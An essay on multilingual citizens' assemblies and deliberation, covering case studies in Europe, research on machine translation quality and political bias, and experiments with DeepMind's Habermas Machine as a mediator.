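At the drafting stage, facilitators typed proposals into a spreadsheet, and Google Translate translated them into the group's other languages. One French speaker's *égalité* went through an interpreter to a Romanian facilitator, who wrote it down in Romanian, and the software then translated it back into French as *émancipation*. Equality compares people's standing, whereas emancipation implies that somebody has yet to be freed, so the two words could lead to different recommendations. Nobody could easily tell where the meaning had changed. Tests of machine translation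 could show whether a newer system would avoid this mistake, but mistakes would still be hard to trace through a chain of people and programs.

In the same session, Swedish and Romanian participants misunderstood each other about the welfare state because their countries' histories had given them different ideas of what one is. Even the best translation of the term would not have resolved the misunderstanding.

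English kept a special position. One facilitator told a group that a proposal that was good in English should be satisfactory. In the 2025 panel, people could speak any of 24 languages, but each room still edited a defining English text, which anyone who read English could check directly. A machine translated the text at once into four other major languages, and interpreters covered the rest. Pope reports that machine quality drops for less widely spoken languages. Rannik recalls that one system rendered "foot and mouth disease" as "football and infantry".

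The Conference also had an online platform, which took contributions in all 24 languages, according to Europokune. This made it easier to contribute, but it is less clear how much people read and answered each other across languages, which deliberation requires.

The researcher who observed the Conference also ran a focus group in 2023 for another EU project. Participants in that project came from several countries and had debated online with fully automatic interpretation. A middle-aged woman from a rural area said that the discussion would have gone more smoothly in English only. Her complaint about the interpretation was probably fair, but when asked about her own English, she admitted that she could not have followed an English-only discussion.

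### Translators who interrupt

The most interesting evidence for multilingual meetings comes from political activists. Between 2002 and 2010 the European Social Forum, a regional offshoot of the World Social Forum, brought together social movements, trade unions and NGOs from across the continent to debate alternatives to existing policy. As part of about ten years of fieldwork, the sociologist Nicole Doerr compared its multilingual preparatory meetings with single-language national meetings in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Translators contribute to democratic debate*, she had expected the multilingual assemblies to work less well, but found that they worked better and were more democratic.

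Her explanation rests on what she calls political translation, which *Can democracy work in multiethnic, multilingual social movements?* (Doerr, 2018) distinguishes from linguistic translation. Political translation is a set of practices, some of them deliberately disruptive, that activists and community organisers use to challenge inequalities in a discussion and press the powerful to work with those who have less power. It addresses "positional misunderstandings", which arise from people's unequal positions of race, gender or class, even among those who speak the same language. In every monolingual group that Doerr studied, these misunderstandings led to a crisis and split the group into factions.

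Levine (2018), in *Review of Political Translation*, describes the translators who did this work as a "third voice within deliberation", who speak up so that particular people are heard and understood. Their role differed from that of ordinary participants and neutral chairs. Doerr gives examples of translators who went on strike and spoke out themselves. Striking gives translators considerable influence because a meeting that depends on translation cannot simply continue without it. Suppose Emine asks who consulted the neighbourhood, and the chair thanks her and moves on to the next item. An EU interpreter would translate what the chair said, while a political translator might stop and tell the room that nobody had answered her question.

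Doerr argues that groups with more languages do better partly because a language barrier is visible. Everybody accepts that understanding will take work, and once they are working on the words they also notice other differences. People who share a language more easily assume that they have understood each other. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* reports that she also points to "procedural slowness", meaning that waiting for the interpretation lengthens the discussion and makes people put more effort into listening. The European meetings had stricter rules for speaking and deciding than national meetings, and a majority of participants found them more inclusive and transparent.

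Fieldwork cannot separate these causes. Many of the same activists took part at both levels, so the difference is unlikely to come only from more considerate people attending the European meetings. But it could come from the stricter rules, which a monolingual group could also adopt. The activists had also chosen to be there and agreed on a good deal politically, unlike a random sample of residents. *Translating democracy* (Doerr, 2012) makes the more modest claim that using several languages in the same forum did not make deliberation less inclusive than in national meetings. The old hierarchy of languages also persisted. English, French, Italian and German dominated, about a tenth of participants spoke no English, and Eastern Europeans adapted to others' languages more than Western Europeans did.

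Still, her findings pose a problem for developers. They usually aim to make machine interpreting fast and unnoticeable, but a system that achieved both would remove the pause and the visible barrier that may have helped. It would also translate the chair's move to the next item without comment, even if somebody's question had gone unanswered. A developer could instruct a model to interrupt in such cases, but somebody would have to decide on whose behalf it should do so. Participants could argue about that decision with an activist in the room, but it is less clear whom they could challenge about a model's instructions.

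### Three languages and no interpreter

In 2021 a national citizens' assembly in Luxembourg, the Biergerkommitee Lëtzebuerg 2050, deliberated without translation. Members spoke Luxembourgish, French or German as they liked, and the others were expected to understand. Verhasselt (2024) reports in *Towards Multilingual Deliberative Democracy* that neither members nor moderators complained about the arrangement, and many considered it an advantage.

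It worked because the organisers required everyone to have at least a passive knowledge of all three languages. Luxembourg's schools teach all three, but a newcomer like Emine would not have qualified. *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly* (Verhasselt, 2026) used surveys and interviews to study how members saw the process. Members described the discussions as respectful and of high quality, which they attributed partly to the strict selection. They were more divided about access, because the languages brought in people of different backgrounds but may also have kept others out. These are again participants' own ratings, and they don't include the views of people excluded by the language requirement.

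The exclusion matters more in Luxembourg than it might elsewhere. Verhasselt (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Amidst the Tower of Babel*, a dissertation on the Biergerkommitee and a later climate assembly, notes that a large share of residents are foreign nationals without electoral rights. An assembly could give them a say that elections do not, if they can take part. Using one common language is even more exclusionary. In 2009 the European Citizens' Consultations held discussions in each member state, followed by a summit for 150 of the participants. The organisers chose them for their English, so interested people with weaker English were left out. Verhasselt adds that much information was lost between the national discussions and the summit.

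### A phone on every table in Esch

The assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, by contrast, chose not to name a working language. The city sent 10,000 invitations in five languages, and 40 randomly selected residents began meeting in March 2026. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026), who helped the city design the assembly, describe it in *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country*. Their account ends in June, when the assembly was still working on its recommendations.

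Human interpreters translated the plenary presentations. For the small groups, the facilitators planned to mix languages at each table and have facilitators and members translate for one another. They gave this up after the first session because constant interpreting slowed the conversation, some people hesitated to speak, and members couldn't finish each other's half-formed thoughts. The facilitators then organised the tables by language, and members who were comfortable in several languages moved between tables. One Turkish speaker sat with the French speakers while her husband interpreted for her. If Marc and Emine had been members of this assembly, they would probably have spent most of it at different tables.

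The activists Doerr studied put up with procedural slowness and came to value it, while in Esch it made people fall silent. Several differences between the meetings could explain this. Esch had no professional interpreters at the mixed tables, and its members had not chosen to spend their free time on politics. The contrast suggests that slowness helps only when somebody has organised it well.

The assembly in Esch used Dembrane, a platform that transcribes and summarises group discussions. A phone in the middle of each table recorded the conversation, and members could pause it to speak off the record. At the end, members and facilitators went through the summary together and corrected its errors. The platform then translated the results, so one facilitator who spoke no French could read in English what the French-speaking tables had discussed. When they got stuck in a second or third language,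 some members also used ordinary translation apps, which were sometimes slow.

Having people check the output is a sensible safeguard against summaries like the one that lost Emine's story. But the members corrected the summary of their own conversation before it was translated. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry describe no similar check on the translation, where a reader at another table would have the most difficulty noticing an error. The transcripts also leave out who was speaking. That protects people's privacy, but nobody can use the transcripts to repeat Gerber's analysis and find out whether the women at a table spoke half as much as the men.

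The software made it easier for tables that each spoke one language to exchange conclusions. Members learned what other tables had concluded and could presumably respond in the plenary, but they had less chance to question people from other language groups while those people were still forming their views. The arrangement may have clearly helped people get a fair hearing, since they could speak in the language they knew best and still reach the whole assembly. It is more doubtful that it helped them understand each other, and the 2009 consultations show how much can be lost when groups talk separately and pass their results upwards.

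The facilitators agreed that the technology had helped greatly, and MacDonald-Nelson and Terry conclude that the open choice of languages produced a more representative group than any single language could have. That conclusion is plausible, but Esch ran no single-language assembly for comparison. Dembrane's co-founder was also in the room throughout to make sure the platform worked, which most towns could not count on. And because every table changed over at the same time, we cannot tell from the assembly whether mixed tables failed because of the languages or because of the improvised interpreting. Keeping half of them mixed, with a machine translating each remark as people spoke, would have helped separate the two explanations, although an experiment with 40 members would have been very small.

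## What tests of machine translation find

Tests of machine translation can separate translation errors from the other difficulties of a multilingual meeting. Researchers give several systems the same sentences and score the output, usually without involving a listener. A good score means the output resembles a competent translation, but it doesn't show that a listener understood the speaker.

### How to score a translation

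BLEU, a widely used metric, counts the words and short word sequences that a machine's output shares with a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference. A wrong translation can therefore score higher than a correct one. In 2011 an Austrian member of the European Parliament said in German that Europe has freedom of the press, and the official French version is "En Europe la presse est libre" (in Europe the press is free). The output "En Europe, nous avons la liberté de la presse" would be correct but would share little with the reference beyond "En Europe" and "la presse". The output "En Europe la presse n'est pas libre" has the opposite meaning and would get the higher score.

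Machine translation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *XNLIeu* (2024), a study of English sentences translated into Basque, gives the example "No, I live off campus", which a system translated to mean "I don't live off campus". The system had treated the "no" as part of the claim. This weakness matters in a debate, where people often answer each other with "no", although current systems probably make the mistake less often.

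COMET is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the source sentence, the machine's output and a reference translation, so it can reward a good paraphrase. But its scores are not comparable across language pairs, and a translation can get a high score for overall quality even if it changes what the speaker was for or against. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, object that BLEU and COMET both reward surface similarity and adequacy, but neither directly tests whether the translation preserves the speaker's opinion.

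For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues had professional translators check machine translations of English test questions into nine European languages. The translators highlighted each faulty passage, labelled it as a problem of accuracy or of fluency and style, graded it major or minor, and wrote a minimal correction. In one question translated into French, "Wrong" in the moral sense became *Faux*, which means factually false. In an assembly, the same error would make a speaker who called something unjust appear to be calling it untrue.

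Expert marking is too slow for large tests. Thellmann and colleagues had 25 passages per language and one translator for each. Language models can do the marking instead, but they often disagree with the experts about whether there is an error or where it is. The best of the four models in the study, GPT-5.2, scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 means marking the same passages as the experts, and the weakest scored 0.13.

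Experts can also miss errors that aren't on their list. Emine's reproach could reach Marc as a helpful suggestion even if every noun were translated correctly. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) used separate codes for formality, directness and softening language to compare English messages with GPT-4.5's Japanese versions, and tests of translated political talk need similar codes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad survey, concludes that models reproduce the surface markers of politeness without reliably applying its norms across cultures. That conclusion isn't specific to translation, but it is a reason not to trust polite-sounding output.

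### Which speakers the models translate best

A model might also translate some politicians better than others. Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*. They assembled European Parliament debates from 2009 to 2011, with every sentence in 21 languages and labeled with the speaker's political group. Five openly available models of modest size each translated the 23,386 sentences from 2011 from every language into the 20 others, which makes 420 language pairs and almost ten million translations per model. The models were Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

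Averaging the raw scores would be misleading, because a score of 40 into English and one of 15 into Estonian (both invented for illustration) may reflect equally good translations. Lerner and Yvon therefore used a Borda count, a voting method that uses only rankings. In each language pair, the worst-translated party gets 0 points, the next one gets 1, and so on.

| Party | Spanish to English | Danish to Polish | Average points |
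|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46.0 (2 points) | 22.1 (1 point) | 1.5 |
| B | 44.0 (1 point) | 22.3 (2 points) | 1.5 |
| C | 41.0 (0 points) | 21.0 (0 points) | 0 |

Over many language pairs, a model that favoured no party would give each an average of about 1 point. Here A and B tie, and C always comes last. The points don't reflect the size of the gaps, so A's lead of 2.0 over B in the first pair counts the same as B's lead of 0.2 in the second. The Parliament had eight groups (counting members without a group as one), so the points in the study ran from 0 to 7 and a fair average was 3.5. The ranges below cover all five models.

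| Group | Borda points by overlap (BLEU) | Borda points by learned score (COMET) |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.4–5.2 | 5.8–6.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 4.8–5.2 | 5.2–5.8 |
| Liberals | 4.7–5.1 | 4.5–5.3 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.0–4.2 | 3.2–4.3 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 2.8–3.3 | 3.4–4.5 |
| Greens | 3.4–3.8 | 1.1–1.6 |
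| Members without a group | 1.5–2.2 | 0.8–2.4 |
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.1–1.4 | 0.3–0.9 |

The three large groups around the centre did best with every model and both metrics. The radical left and the members without a group did badly on both metrics, so the models' bias was not simply towards the left or right. The choice of metric can matter a lot, since the Greens were about average by overlap but close to the bottom by the learned score.

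The score gaps behind these rankings are small. For translations into English, one of the models had overlap scores between 39.8 for the radical left and 41.6 for the centre-left, averaged over source languages. The gaps between languages are far larger. The biggest Llama model scored 48.7 when translating from Spanish into English and 33.2 from Lithuanian. Lerner and Yvon also ranked the source languages by Borda count, which gave each language 0 to 19 points, with an average of 9.5 if all were treated equally. English averaged 18.9 with all five models, and Lithuanian averaged between 0.2 and 1.2. Estonian scored nearly as low. On this evidence, a Lithuanian member of an EU panel is more likely to be translated poorly because of their language than because they hold unusual opinions.

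Part of English's lead may come from how the Parliament translates its debates. Lerner and Yvon mention that the compilers of an earlier collection of debates assumed official translations from 2004 onwards had passed through a third language. If translators produced the Estonian reference from an English version, a model translating from that version has an advantage. But this can't explain why Lithuanian did so much worse than Bulgarian or Romanian. The amount of training text and the complexity of Lithuanian word forms are more likely reasons.

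Lerner and Yvon used automatic metrics for the party result because there were too many translations for people to read, and they want human judges to confirm it on a smaller sample before anyone acts on it. They also could not afford to run the largest models. The pattern hardly changed between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone may not remove it, but the strongest models in use in late 2026 are much better than either.

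Topic is another possible explanation, since a radical party may talk about things that are harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee as a stand-in for topic and found that topic and party each had an independent effect in most language pairs. But committee is a coarse measure, since two members can discuss fishing quotas in very different styles. Human translators may also have put an angry speech into freer French than a procedural one, which would lower any machine's overlap score for it.

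In a follow-up, *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, Lerner and Yvon looked for the cause in training. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. Parties whose speeches had high perplexity also tended to get worse translations, and the ranking was much the same before and after the later stage of training, which uses human ratings and instructions. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the bias comes mostly from the initial training text. The correlation is based on only eight parties, so it isn't conclusive.

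The follow-up also measured perplexity on party manifestos and national parliamentary debates, which extended the work to 36 languages. In ten languages with enough manifestos to compare party families, the models found social democrats' manifestos easiest to predict and nationalists' hardest. Nobody scored translations of these texts, so it is untested whether models also translate the less predictable ones worse. If they do, a resident who puts an unusual thought in unusual words would face the same problem, because her words are also hard to predict. The model would translate her contributions worst when she adds something new to the discussion.

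### Moral content, certainty and loaded words

An overall quality score doesn't show which part of a message a translation damaged. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) tested moral content specifically. Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for about $200. Annotators had already labelled the posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski then trained simple classifiers to detect these concerns in each language. The moral content seems to have largely survived translation, since the Polish classifiers did almost as well as the English ones, with typical gaps of 0.01 to 0.02 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

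This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to recognise whether people are arguing from fairness or from loyalty, but it is weaker evidence that translation preserves what each person said. "The rich should pay their fair share" and "stop whining about fairness" are both about fairness, so a translation could reverse the speaker's position and keep the label. Claude Sonnet also judged the translations of about 200 posts from each of ten subsets. It rated 94.6 per cent free of problems and found errors, a category that included reversed meanings, in 1.5 per cent. A human validated the scores, but they are probably inflated because the same model did the translating and the judging.

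Translation preserved moral content better than slang and tone, and posts with a lot of African American English were among the lowest scoring. Skórski expects the main result to hold for other Slavic languages, which seems plausible, but it may not hold for cultures less similar to English-speaking ones. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, found that translations preserve labels less well when they ignore cultural factors.

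*Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) examines how speakers signal emotion and certainty by comparing transcripts of Russian presidents' press conferences at G8 and G20 summits with the official English translations and with Google Translate's output. The Russian transcripts contained fewer emotional words than is usual in Russian media texts. Both translations contained about as many as is usual in English, which suggests that the human translators and Google Translate both shifted the tone towards the English norm.

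The human translations used a wider variety of words than the machine translations, especially epistemic words, which concern knowledge and belief. Human translators chose synonyms to fit each context and used a slightly wider range of them than the Russian original, while Google Translate repeatedly used the most common one. The same difference appeared in three classic Russian novels, where it was statistically significant for epistemic words. The press conferences contained only about 12,000 Russian words, and Comstock and colleagues counted words without checking what each sentence did, so the study can't show how often the translations would mislead a reader. It also tested Google Translate rather than a language model that users can instruct to preserve hedges.

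Turkish shows why such words matter. Its verbs can carry the ending *-miş*, which signals that the speaker heard or inferred something rather than witnessed it. If Emine says *kimseye sormamışlar*, she means "apparently they asked nobody". If the translation drops "apparently", her second-hand report becomes a flat accusation, and Marc might reasonably demand proof.

Translating Turkish into French through English also loses the distinction between formal and informal "you", which both Turkish and French have, so the machine has to guess which to use in French. Gender causes the opposite problem, since Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", and a translator into English usually has to pick one. Skórski found that gender agreement errors recurred in Polish even though the instructions had asked for correct agreement. A woman who keeps hearing herself translated as a man may well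 stop talking, even though one wrong ending would not obscure an assembly's recommendation.

Some changes cancel out over many texts. In *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) compared three older translation models in five languages and found shifts in sentiment, but none consistent enough to call a bias. But when Shafiabadi and Yvon tested twelve multilingual models, none reliably preserved the speaker's stance in every language direction tested. A model could fail that standard because of one bad direction, so the result doesn't show that models usually distort opinions. Still, an organiser can't choose one of these models and assume that it will preserve stance in all the assembly's languages.

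A single word in a request can also change which language a model translates into. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming the language. They wrote the request in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses. The models often picked a language, and their choices changed with the word used. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, every model tended to choose Russian. Hebrew requests led to Arabic. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification, surely the right response, more often than the others.

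Nobody sends an assembly's interpreter a request like that, and Gorovaia and colleagues report patterns without testing their statistical significance. They also warn that a choice of language is not a political endorsement. The finding is still relevant because models resolved a contested reference without telling the user. In a dialogue about a border conflict, people often say "our neighbours", "the occupied part" or "the other side". A translator who makes such a phrase specific takes a position on which people or place it means. Gorovaia and colleagues also cite a study of Hebrew and English in which translations into English leaned left and translations into Hebrew leaned right, though not with every model.

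Translators often have conflicting duties, for example to the speaker's exact words and to the listener those words will hurt. Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *ETHICA-MT* that models faced with such conflicts default to representing the original faithfully. Most organisers would want that, although it rules out interruptions like those of Doerr's activist translators.

### Five systems against 26 interpreters

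Interpreting speech is harder than translating text because the system has to recognize the words correctly and begin before the speaker has finished. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. They interpreted two parts of a prepared speech on AI by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and two parts of an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. The recordings and system versions date from February 2026 or earlier.

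Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, judged whether each key message would have reached a listener. They counted an error as major if it distorted or lost the message, and gave a minor error a fifth of that weight. On the second part of the speech, the best system made five major errors and ten minor ones, for a total of 7.0, which was better than 21 of the 26 humans. It also scored 7.0 on the first part, where it beat 22 of them.

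On the first part of the interview, the same system's total doubled to 14.4, better than only three people, while the professionals averaged 7.9. On the second part, a different system did best of the five systems, also with 14.4. It beat ten people, but the professionals averaged 9.1. Two systems did worse than every human on all four passages, so the quality of machine interpreting varies widely between products.

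Humans and machines also made different kinds of errors. Under pressure, interpreters left things out, and the stronger ones mostly dropped details and items in a list. On the first part of the interview, the machines averaged only 0.8 major omissions, against 3.1 for the humans, but 12.8 major errors of meaning or logic, against 4.0. Ding notes that an omission leaves listeners with less information, while a distortion can give them false information with no sign that it is wrong. Ding did not test this on listeners, but it seems right, and it means that two translations with the same number of errors may not be equally reliable.

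Some systems made two mistakes that no human made. The first came from running two speakers together. The guest said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "not at all", but the best system joined the remarks and produced Chinese for something like "thank you for not making me attend in person". None of the systems' outputs distinguished between speakers. In another passage, Amodei said that the "march" of progress had been constant, and four of the five systems translated "march" as the month.

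The study uses one speech and one interview, so any difference in results between them could come from spontaneity, the speaker, the pace or the recording. Results for English and Chinese may not hold for Turkish and Luxembourgish. Ding also left out several prominent systems, including OpenAI's speech service, because they did not fit the selection criteria. Other studies Ding reviews disagree about unscripted speech. One from 2021 found machines nearly level with humans in how much information they conveyed, while a recent Polish–English comparison ranked professionals first, students second and machines last.

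Still, deliberation has most of the features that made the interview difficult. People speak without a script, correct themselves halfway, answer remarks made a minute earlier and leave sentences for others to finish. A phrase such as "not at all" cannot be understood without knowing who said it and to whom. A discussion among residents is probably harder than Ding's interview, which had two native speakers with standard accents and clear sound. Some residents may be speaking French as a third language, and there may be background noise.

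Assemblies also have some advantages. Marc can say that he didn't understand, which nobody watching a recorded interview can do, and a facilitator can ask people to speak one at a time. The expert presentations at the start of an assembly resemble the prepared speech, and written contributions need no speech recognition. Ding's results therefore suggest that if an assembly can afford only a few interpreters, they may help more at the tables than at the presentations, where Esch used them.

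### Errors that fall on one group

Average accuracy doesn't show whose remarks were mistranslated. Suppose 100 people make ten remarks each, and a model mistranslates 50 of the 1,000, which makes it 95 per cent accurate. If the errors are spread evenly, no one has more than one remark mistranslated. But if all the errors are in the remarks of the ten people who speak Turkish, the model has mistranslated half of what they said.

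Errors that affect participants equally still do harm. If the model misrepresents Marc as often as Emine, Emine still hasn't had a fair hearing. But if the aim is to find out what a large group thinks, such errors partly cancel, and adding participants helps. Errors that all push in one direction don't cancel, so adding participants only makes the organiser more confident of a wrong result.

McNemar's test, which Shafiabadi and Yvon adapted for stance, can show whether a model's translation errors favour one side. It uses only the texts whose stance changed in translation and compares the number that changed in each direction. If 30 remarks against the café terraces came out in favour and 30 in favour came out against, the model is unreliable but doesn't favour a side. If the numbers are 50 and 10, the model has shifted the debate towards the terraces, although it made the same number of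 errors. One would also have to run the test separately for each language, because a bias against Turkish speakers could be hidden in the total.

The evidence that translation errors are uneven is strongest for languages and dialects. All five of Lerner and Yvon's models performed badly on Lithuanian and Estonian. In a set of Arabic tweets about mental health, *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) traced about a third of the critical errors to dialect, and these mistranslations often read as fluent English. The evidence about political groups is consistent across models, but it relies on automatic scores and the gaps are smaller. It is reason enough to check whether machines mistranslate members of radical parties, but too weak to conclude that they do.

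People who receive a translation are badly placed to check it, and Al Sharou, in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation*, warns that marginalised communities may suffer most from unnoticed errors. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) warned that people would think they understood each other better than they did. Better systems could make this false confidence worse for people who still receive errors, because listeners have little reason to doubt a translation after hearing fifty good ones.

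An organiser can find some of the unevenness between languages in advance. Bilingual residents could check translations of 50 typical meeting remarks in each of the assembly's languages, and in the dialects people speak, and mark those that change the speaker's position. Fifty remarks are too few to detect a slight bias, but enough to reveal a language in which the model gets one remark in five wrong. The organiser could then hire a human interpreter for that language and use machine translation for the others.

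## Experiments within one country: the Habermas Machine and public willingness

Translation scores don't measure how readers respond to the translations. To find out whether a model helps a group agree, researchers have to test it with a real group and measure what the members do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's drafting system, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone wrote in English, so the experiments show how a machine mediator performs when no translation is needed. They also make it easier to see which parts of the mediator depend on the people it learned from.

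The machine runs on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, and the participants used it in 2023, so the results come from an earlier generation of AI.

### From private opinions to a group statement

The machine works as a "caucus mediator", which hears each person privately and then makes a proposal to everyone. Groups usually have five members, who never talk to each other. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes and goes as follows.

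1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and most people gave both a position and a reason.
2. A generative model with 70 billion parameters reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A much smaller model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, going by what that member wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the procedure to get several winners.
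5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the one they rank highest goes back to the group.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine drafts again, using the opinions, the earlier statement and the critiques, and the members rank the revised statements.
8. In a final vote, the members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The generative model was trained on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on participants' rankings. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the predicted rankings and the election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. The machine's success therefore depended mainly on predicting what particular people would like.

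### An election with three voters

The quarrel over café tables shows how the election works. Marc and Emine now have a third member in their group, Ana, who lives above one of the cafés and wants to sleep. To keep things short, the generative model writes only three candidates:

- A: "The tables may stay out until midnight, because a town needs a lively square."
- B: "The tables must go in at ten, so that residents have quiet."
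- C: "The tables may stay out until eleven this summer, and the town will ask the neighbourhood before deciding for good."

The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc | A | C | B |
| Emine | C | B | A |
| Ana | B | C | A |

Each person ranked a different statement first, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. C beats A by two to one because Emine and Ana prefer it, and beats B by two to one because Emine and Marc prefer it. C therefore wins, although only Emine ranked it first.

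Majorities can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest majority. It also handles near-duplicates, which a generative model often writes. If C beat both A and B, two versions of C would each still beat them, so they would not split the vote.

If the reward model makes the mistake from the first translation example and interprets Emine's *huzur* as a complaint about noise, it will predict that she ranks B first, C second and A third. B then beats C by two to one and also beats A, so the machine proposes B, quiet after ten. The reward model has predicted eight of the nine pairwise preferences correctly, but the machine still selects the wrong statement.

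Emine's own ranking gives her limited protection, because she can rank only the statements she sees. If C never gets through the simulated election, she has to ask for it in her critique. If the model misreads a participant, the critique round is the main chance to correct the error.

### What people preferred

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked best. In each round the others saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length.

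This is a modest win over amateur mediators. Professionals might have done better, and human mediators can normally ask questions, which these could not do. The machine's speed is more impressive, since it took seconds and the humans took minutes.

A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human-written ones, less like the writer's personal opinion, and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters saw no significant difference between machine and human in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

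In three separate cohorts, people preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. To check whether they liked it more simply because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements generated with and without those critiques. People ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone who wants participants to get a real answer, because a machine wrote both sets of statements and only one set drew on the participants' objections.

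### Whether groups moved closer together

Participants also rated a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussion. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 minus 20), and one that splits three to two scores 20. In the three cohorts, agreement rose on average by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average gain amounts to about one such switch in every five discussions.

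In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Yet participants reported after 60.3 per cent of rounds that their view had stayed the same, and after 30.1 per cent that it had moved closer to the group's.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement, and agreement in their groups did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation does more than exposure to other views, which seems right. But these participants could not ask or answer questions, so the experiment does not compare the machine with a conversation.

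Groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that considering a common text brings people's views closer together, whether a human or the machine drafts it.

### How much of the minority's view survived

A drafter could get high ratings by writing what the majority thinks. To see whether the machine did this, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and estimated a text's stance from where it fell along that line. The estimates were informative but rough. For participants' own opinions, they had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings the participants had given.

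On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group, and the first group statement gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. In the statements revised after the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, somewhat more than the minority's share of the group. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

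These figures are good evidence that the machine did not ignore people who disagreed. They are weaker evidence about whether it preserved their reasons, because the line runs only from agreement to disagreement. A statement could give full weight to Emine's "no" but present noise as her only reason.

### Two hundred people and nine questions

Most participants came from an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, found a group of 200 that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Hearing expert witnesses and learning about the issues take up much of a normal assembly, but these sessions included neither.

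The machine did about as well as before. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion across the assembly moved in one direction on five of them.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
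| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, though this could be due to chance.

Either good arguments or a bias in the machine could push separate groups the same way. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side also moved further towards agreement, and found no significant link. The estimate was positive, though, and the test covered only about 125 group discussions, so it could have missed a modest influence. This check cannot settle the larger question of whether a shared drafter makes separate groups more alike.

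### What would have to change in another country

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only UK residents, but see no reason to think that the results depend on anything distinctive about the UK. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, an account of a public discussion about the system, treats its performance across cultures as an open question. It is plausible that the procedure would work elsewhere, since people in many places may like being offered a text that addresses their objections, but this is much less plausible for the parts of the system trained on data from British participants.

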